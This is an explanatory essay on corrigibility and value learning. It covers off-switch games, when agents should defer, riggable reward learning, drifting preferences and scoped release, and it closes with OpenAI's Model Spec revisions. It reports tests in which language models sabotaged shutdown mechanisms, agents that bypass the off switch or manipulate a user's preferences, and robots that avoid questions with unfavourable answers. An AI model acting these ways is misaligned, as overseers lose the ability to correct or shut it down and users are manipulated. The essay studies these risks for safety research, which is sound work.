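If the agent always defers, the person cannot tell whether a program is legacy or modern. Their best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the agent instead runs legacy programs without asking and defers only about modern ones, the average rises to 1.75. The best agent therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though neither side makes mistakes and both want the same thing.

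Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer, and that a person who knows everything the agent knows can safely make every decision. Likewise, if one side can tell the other everything it knows, the listener can decide alone. Preference elicitation gives information only to the agent, so the better it works, the less reason the agent has to defer. An agent that explains its plans gives information to people.

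Partial improvements can make the agent defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting the person see the full version number instead of only its first digit has this effect, even though it raises the best average result from 1 to 1.33. Giving the agent less information, or letting it send a few more messages, can also reduce deference in some games. The researchers leave open how common such cases are outside their examples.

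Acting alone is best here only if we judge by the payoffs in the table. Garber and colleagues note that such payoffs may not capture everything the person cares about. If they don't, an agent that bypasses the switch to increase those payoffs may be doing harm.

### Who applies the stopping rule

An agent can reasonably decide for itself when to stop asking questions, as long as people can still correct the result. Deciding when to stop obeying is different, because an agent with a faulty model would use that same model to decide. People can use evidence that the agent's posterior excludes. A programmer who reads Carey's faulty code may spot the wrong sign, and the person living with option A knows they are unhappy with it.

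The first example gives a rough estimate of how an outside rule forcing the agent to defer changes the expected result. Suppose the agent puts the probability that its action is good at 0.99, and the person is wrong 5% of the time. If the 0.99 is correct, deferring lowers the expected result from 9.8 to 9.4. If the agent's model is wrong and the true probability is 0.6, deferring raises it from 2 to 5.5. The rule therefore loses 0.4 in the first case and gains 3.5 in the second, so it is worth having if the chance that the model is wrong in this way exceeds about 10%. An agent that took this chance into account would defer without being forced, so the rule matters for agents that have wrongly dismissed that possibility.

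Several designs try to make deference independent of what the agent has learned. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the agent five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing its task. Nayebi weights these objectives so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. In the off-switch game, this agent always waits for the person, however confident it is and whoever has more information. If it learns the objectives with small errors, the probability of a violation stays small.

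Benavoli and colleagues likewise give shutdown instructions absolute priority over tasks, because under any ordinary weighting a valuable enough task could justify ignoring them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a method for making an agent with any goal accept updates to that goal. It notes that the off-switch result, by contrast, requires an agent that is already trying to maximise the person's utility, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

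These designs still depend on training that works. MIRI warns that an agent trained to accept correction may learn a rough imitation of that trait that fails when the agent becomes more capable. Benavoli and colleagues describe tests in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models tested resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and should outrank a user's request.

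Constant supervision also takes up a lot of people's limited time, as the file-deletion example shows. *The Oversight Game* (2025) separates the question of when to use limited human oversight from the question of what people want, so its answer to the first does not depend on how uncertain the agent is about their preferences.

How well an outside rule works also depends on the people who apply it. Nayebi proves that an agent can be perfectly obedient and still do more harm than good. The guarantee that people benefit on average requires them to press the switch whenever their information suggests that the action is worse than shutdown, and requires shutdown itself to be harmless on average. A person who approves every request provides no protection. If the action has a 0.6 chance of being good, deferring to such a person is worth 2, the same as having no off switch.

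## Should value learning ever count as finished before deployment?

The idea that value learning should never count as finished before deployment can mean three things:

- never stop updating: later evidence about what people want can always change what the agent has learned
- never stop asking: the agent keeps putting questions to people for as long as it operates, if only rarely
- never stop deferring: people can always correct, overrule or switch off the agent, however much it has learned

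A developer can accept one of these and reject the others, and an argument for one may do little for another.

### Situations that no question covered

Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations after deployment. OpenAI makes a similar point in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses the company's public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI, real use produces rare cases that appear only at scale, and no training process can cover them all.

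An agent can sometimes handle a new situation without asking a new question. If the agent with options A, B and C has learned that w is 0.8 and then finds option D, the formula gives D a utility of 16, so the agent doesn't need to ask anything. But suppose the new option is E, which scores 10 on both counts and also sends the person's medical records to strangers. No earlier option affected privacy, so neither score measures it. The agent gives E a utility of 10, ranks it above A, and calculates an expected loss of zero.

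Further updating on the person's choices among A, B and C would not reveal the mistake, because those choices contain no information about privacy. Asking more questions would help only if the agent noticed that E was unusual. The person might see the problem immediately. New situations are therefore a better reason for the agent to defer to the person than to keep learning indefinitely, as long as the person hears about E before the agent acts.

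### Preferences that change, and systems that change them

Most of the rules for when to stop asking treat preferences as fixed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research that contradicts this. People's priorities shift between adolescence and old age, and hunger changes how patient they are. Asking about preferences can also alter them, because after choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more, especially if they had no firm preference before. They also favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two figures give the same information.

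What an agent has learned about preferences can go out of date as those preferences change. Suppose the agent has learned that w is between 0.5 and 1 and has chosen A, so its maximum regret is 1. If w can drift by up to 0.02 a month, then after m months w could be as low as 0.5 − 0.02m, and the maximum regret is 1 + 0.2m. With a tolerance of 1.5, the agent needs new evidence after two and a half months, and periodically after that for as long as the drift continues. The results in which an agent asks its mentor less and less often assume that the mentor's policy stays the same.

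*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly argues that a system that closely follows a society's past preferences will fit its people less and less well as norms change.

Continued updating creates a different problem when the agent can influence the preferences it is learning. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, a user who values conspiracy theories at −100 in his natural state. Exposure turns him into a believer who values them at +100, but he returns to his natural state if the agent leaves him alone. What the agent should do depends on whether it should go by Bob's preferences in his natural state or his preferences as a believer.

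| Whose judgement counts | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him, if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone if he starts in his natural state, but keeps him a believer if he starts as one |
| Every possible Bob's, with none worse off than without the agent | Nothing |

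If developers learn a reward function once and then train an agent to maximise it, they may in effect be judging everything that follows by what Bob wanted when he was interviewed. Carroll and colleagues call this danger "reward lock-in". If Bob was a believer at the time and later loses his belief by chance, the agent will convert him back. Retraining the agent on fresh answers may not help, because a believer will say he wants to keep believing.

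Following someone's original wishes can also leave them miserable. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An agent that follows his original wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there.

An agent that plans over a shorter period has less incentive to influence people, because it gains nothing from manipulation that works slowly. But short-term planning can encourage clickbait, which attracts attention at the expense of the user's later trust. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what an agent should optimise. Each either risked influence that people might not want or made the agent too cautious to do much. Their examples are small and invented, so they show that each definition can fail, but not how often it would.

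These results support letting the agent keep updating only if something else limits how it may influence people. They also expose a weakness in deference, because once Bob is a believer, he does not want to overrule the agent. The off switch then protects him only if someone the agent has not influenced can also press it.

### Changing one's mind on reflection

People also revise their values by thinking about them. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order a burger. She may have reconsidered how she wants to live, or she may just be hungry.

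An agent that always updates on Alice's latest request will order the burger, and one that has finished learning will refuse. A third agent might predict what Alice would want after careful thought and act on that. The Model Spec OpenAI published in October 2026 rejects this last approach (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Under the Spec, the model may point out something the user has overlooked, such as the likelihood of regretting an angry email, but it should not treat its forecast of the user's eventual choice "as a decision the user has already made".

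Under this rule, even a perfect forecast would not entitle the agent to decide. Reflection is therefore a reason to keep deferring even when the agent has nothing left to learn. Some decisions have to be made now, although people can go on reflecting forever. In those cases, the agent can act on the person's current answer if it avoids closing off choices the person might make later.

### The value of a way back

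To calculate how much those choices are worth, suppose the agent knows that w is between 0.5 and 1 and can choose A, B, C or D. The chosen option yields its utility in each of two periods, and the agent will learn w exactly at the end of the first. On average, D yields 12.5 per period and A yields 7.5. An agent that knows w can pick the best option and average 14.3.

| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
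|---|---|---|---|
| Take D, with no way back | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| Take A, then switch to the best option | 7.5 | 14.3 | 21.8 |
| Take D, then switch to the best option | 12.5 | 14.3 | 26.8 |

The option value of being able to leave D after learning more is 1.8. Even if the agent cannot leave D, it does better to take D at once, because waiting loses 5 in the first period and gains only 1.8 in the second. If the second period were three times as long, waiting would gain 5.3, and the agent should take A first. Delaying an irreversible choice is justified when its effects last much longer than the delay.

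The calculation supports updating or asking, depending on where the information about w comes from. It does not support waiting indefinitely, because being able to reverse a choice is worth nothing once w is known and can't change. The calculation also depends on the agent's posterior. If the agent is wrongly certain that w is 0.8, it puts the option value at zero. If w is really 0.4, D leaves the person 18 worse off in every period than B or C would, and being able to reverse the choice is worth that whole difference. People who can reverse the agent's choices keep this option even when the agent's calculation gives it no value.

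### Agents that steer what they learn

The main technical argument against learning during deployment is that the agent's present values affect what it learns next. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that assigns 50% probability to only cakes being good and 50% to only deaths being good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It has worked out from earlier evidence that people will say "cake" if it asks.

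If the agent asks, it will value only cake and bake one, which is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split between cake and death, and it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Because 1.5 is more than 1, the agent doesn't ask.

This seems to contradict the theorem that a free answer cannot make an agent worse off on average. But that theorem assumes correct updating, and this agent ignores an answer it can predict until somebody says it aloud. Armstrong's remedy is to require that for every utility function u and every action,

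expected probability that u is right, after the action = probability that u is right now

An agent that expects to hear "cake" must then favour cake already, so it gains nothing by staying silent. Armstrong shows that this condition is too weak. Suppose the agent will be able to make three of one thing or one of the other, but does not yet know which is which. A reliable source is about to say that the harder one to make is the good one. Hearing this leaves both theories at 50%, so it satisfies the condition. But it lowers the agent's expected utility from 1.5 to 1, so the agent will try not to hear it. The equation therefore has to hold given any fact the agent might learn, such as which of the two is easier to make.

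An agent that learns "on the job" has many chances to steer what it learns. Armstrong suggests it could choose whom to ask, use leading questions, or wait until people are tired.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates such behaviour in a simulation. A robot moves around a small grid with money, a stethoscope and two parents. It has to learn whether to be a banker, who gets 10 for the money, or a doctor, who gets 1 for the stethoscope. Each move subtracts 0.1 from its reward. The first parent it asks settles its career, and until then it gives the two careers equal weight. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and compared this robot with one whose goal was defined as whatever the mother would say if asked.

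| What the parents would say | What the ordinary robot does | Reward it expects | True reward | Other robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (robot knows this) | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (robot knows this) | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each parent equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

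The ordinary robot makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it can already predict, avoids a question whose answer would be unfavourable to it, and consults the wrong parent because he is closer. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's actions can push what it expects to learn in a chosen direction, and "uninfluenceable" if the agent is only discovering facts that its actions cannot change.

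One general way to make a learning process uninfluenceable is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent. An agent told to maximise "the reward that somebody will write in this envelope in an hour" can write the reward itself. If the goal is instead the reward somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by forging the note.

This conflicts with some of the reasons for continuing to learn. Carroll and colleagues examine a similar definition, which judges the agent by the preferences people would have had without it. Under that definition, a tutor or therapist gets no credit for helping someone want better things. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Their solution requires people to work out much of the process rigorously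 in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. The agent could keep learning after release, but people would have to finish designing how it learns first.

Armstrong's earlier paper offers an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When people replace its utility function u with v, its total becomes

v − (expected v after the change) + (expected u without the change)

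As with the compensation in Carey's shutdown games, the agent neither gains nor loses when its values change, so it has no reason to resist or cause the change. But it would give up any amount of what it may value later for a tiny gain by its present values, and it may see no reason to preserve the mechanism that updates its values.

Steering is most serious when the agent chooses its own questions and acts on the answers. Developers can reduce the danger by choosing the questions themselves and updating the agent between versions, but the system's behaviour can still affect the people who judge it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that a system that flatters its users can hide how badly it fits their values.

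### Tired supervisors, delay and the lack of a standard

Supervisors also get tired. Nearly half the people in the heart transplant survey gave up before the end, and an agent that keeps asking questions for years will get careless answers. Fatigue is a stronger reason to avoid frequent questions than to stop updating, since an agent can also learn by observing what people do anyway. It is a reason to avoid deference mainly when the agent has to wait for approval at every step. Keeping an off switch available takes much less effort, although somebody has to watch closely enough to know when to press it.

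Delaying deployment can also harm people. By the weights from that same survey, the new policy for allocating hearts did much better than the current one. Waiting until there was nothing left to learn about people's values would have kept the worse policy in use indefinitely. But all three versions of the thesis allow an agent to act while it learns, so this objection to postponing release doesn't count against them. Delay matters more for an agent that has to ask in an emergency. A car that is about to crash cannot wait for a reply, so people have to give it instructions beforehand and review what it did afterwards.

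A developer also needs to know when to release a system, and the view that value learning is never finished doesn't help them decide. It applies equally to a film recommender and to an agent that runs a power grid. It can encourage carelessness, because a developer who expects learning to continue after release may see little reason to do much of it beforehand.

A developer can set a standard for acting without claiming that the learning is over. Expected loss, minimax regret and confidence in performance can each serve as that standard. But each applies to a particular set of options and relies on a particular model of the person, so a release decision based on any of them should apply only within those limits.

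### Release with a stated scope

Regulators approve medicines for particular uses and doses, and reconsider their approval when new side effects appear. A developer could release an agent on similar terms, stating which options it may use, how hard it may optimise, and what will prompt a new review.

In the example where w is between 0.5 and 1, developers could let the agent choose A, B or C but not D, because D could lead to much larger regret. Nobody can list every option open to a general agent. Developers can more easily restrict the accounts, tools and machines it can use, though it may still find unexpected uses for them. They could also require a person's approval for irreversible actions that are otherwise within scope, because people lose option value if the agent is wrong.

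The developer should permit only as much optimisation pressure as it has tested. If it tested best-of-n sampling with up to 32 responses to each prompt, it should permit no more than 32. Likewise, training should move a model no further from its starting point than the developer has tested.

Several events should reopen the questions:

- the agent gains a new tool or ability, or finds an option of a kind that nobody considered
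- the answers contradict each other more often than chance would explain
- the person objects to the results, even if the agent is sure that the objection is a mistake
- a set time passes, such as the two and a half months in the drifting example

The agent cannot be the only judge of whether one of these has happened. It ranked E first because it did not know that privacy mattered. Fixed dates are useful because they do not depend on the agent's confidence or on users noticing a problem.

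An agent released on these terms can keep updating within its scope and can stop asking people about their preferences until something reopens those questions. It has to keep deferring to people throughout, because otherwise nobody could enforce the scope. The scope's boundary is the weak point, because a developer under commercial pressure may widen the agent's permissions faster than the tests justify, and a capable agent may write software or hire people to do what it is not allowed to do directly.

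### Feedback collected once or repeatedly

Developers can collect feedback once, before training, or go back to people repeatedly. Going back keeps the reward model up to date as training changes the model's responses, and Gao and colleagues estimated this benefit. People may also change their minds, which developers can detect directly only by asking the same questions again.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Of the 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session.

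Participants changed their answers to the repeated questions about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart.

This instability made people harder to predict. The researchers trained neural networks on individual participants' answers and tested them on held-out answers. The average error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable than for the 147 who were stable on both counts. A version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together had a smaller gap of 5 points, but it made more mistakes about every group.

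The researchers then trained networks on one session and tested them on the later ones. For the least stable group, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of the four cases. A single round of feedback may therefore go out of date within days for some people. However, the participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients, and two weeks is too short to show slower changes.

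Suppose an agent interviews someone twice and estimates w at 0.7 the first time and 0.3 the second. More feedback does not show what the agent should do about the change.

| Explanation | Best estimate of w | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| The person was tired the second time | 0.7 | A |
| Both interviews were equally noisy | 0.5 | C |
| The person changed their mind | 0.3 | B |

Keswani and colleagues found that many of their more stable participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients. The early answers are the better guide to their preferences if they were getting tired, but the later ones are better if they were working out what mattered to them. Researchers can't tell which happened from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people to explain their answers.

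Asking someone the same question twice in one session and again weeks later gives a rough check on whether their preferences have changed. If the answers differ no more across weeks than within a session, noise is probably enough to explain the differences. If they differ more, something has changed, though it could be the person's mood.

Existing training methods handle these cases differently. Some give more weight to recent choices, which suits a real change of mind, while others try to be robust to random mistakes. A developer who picks the wrong kind will either fit the system to noise or hold people to views they have given up.

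### Published norms that change after release

OpenAI, for example, releases models while still revising its Model Spec, which describes how it wants them to behave. In March 2026, the company said the Spec usually describes behaviour up to about three months ahead of what its models do. Revisions come from public feedback, problems staff find in development, changes in safety policy, and new products or abilities. The company's criteria for a good Spec include "revisability", the ability to change as the company learns without becoming an unstable target.

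OpenAI also explained why its released models do not fully follow the Spec. Training leaves some situations out, and it may lag behind revisions to the Spec or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. OpenAI published test scenarios with this explanation, but they include only a few examples for each rule, so they cannot rule out failures in unusual cases.

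The October revision gives models more room for judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions do not mention, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. A new subsection, described in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what someone wants. The model can therefore keep learning about an individual user after release, without a formal interview.

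According to Mowshowitz, the Spec also tells the model to seek clarification as needed, and to check with the user if it expects that they might not endorse their request on reflection. A new section requires the model to support people's attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down. On paper, then, OpenAI accepts continued updating and permanent deference, and whether the model should ask depends on the situation.

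Unlike a stated scope, the Spec does not specify how much optimisation the company's tests support, or which events would suspend a permission until people had answered more questions. Users and developers cannot override its hard rules, but many of its other rules are defaults that they can change. The October revision made the rule on controlling and communicating side effects one of these defaults. The March explanation had described this rule as favouring reversible actions and minimising irreversible ones. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.
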